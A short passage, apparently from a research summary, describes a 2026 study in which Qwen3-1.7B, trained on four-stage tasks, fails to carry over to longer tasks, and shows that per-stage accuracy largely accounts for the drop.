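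In another experiment, training on short tasks carried over poorly to longer ones. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model from 2025, on four-stage tasks until it completed all of them. The model then completed only 25% of eight-stage tasks and no 16-stage tasks. Even when the researchers supplied the correct earlier steps, its accuracy after the fourth stage was 68.8% on the eight-stage tasks and 50.4% on the 16-stage ones.

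Those accuracies explain most of the collapse. At 68.8% accuracy per stage, the model would complete four further stages 22% of the time, close to the observed 25%. At 50.4%, it would complete twelve about once in 3,700 attempts. The result can therefore be explained without the model's earlier mistakes. The later stages were harder for it to begin with, perhaps because it had not been trained on them or because longer tasks involved more material to keep track of. Training the model directly on the longer tasks improved its results, so training could overcome at least part of the difficulty.
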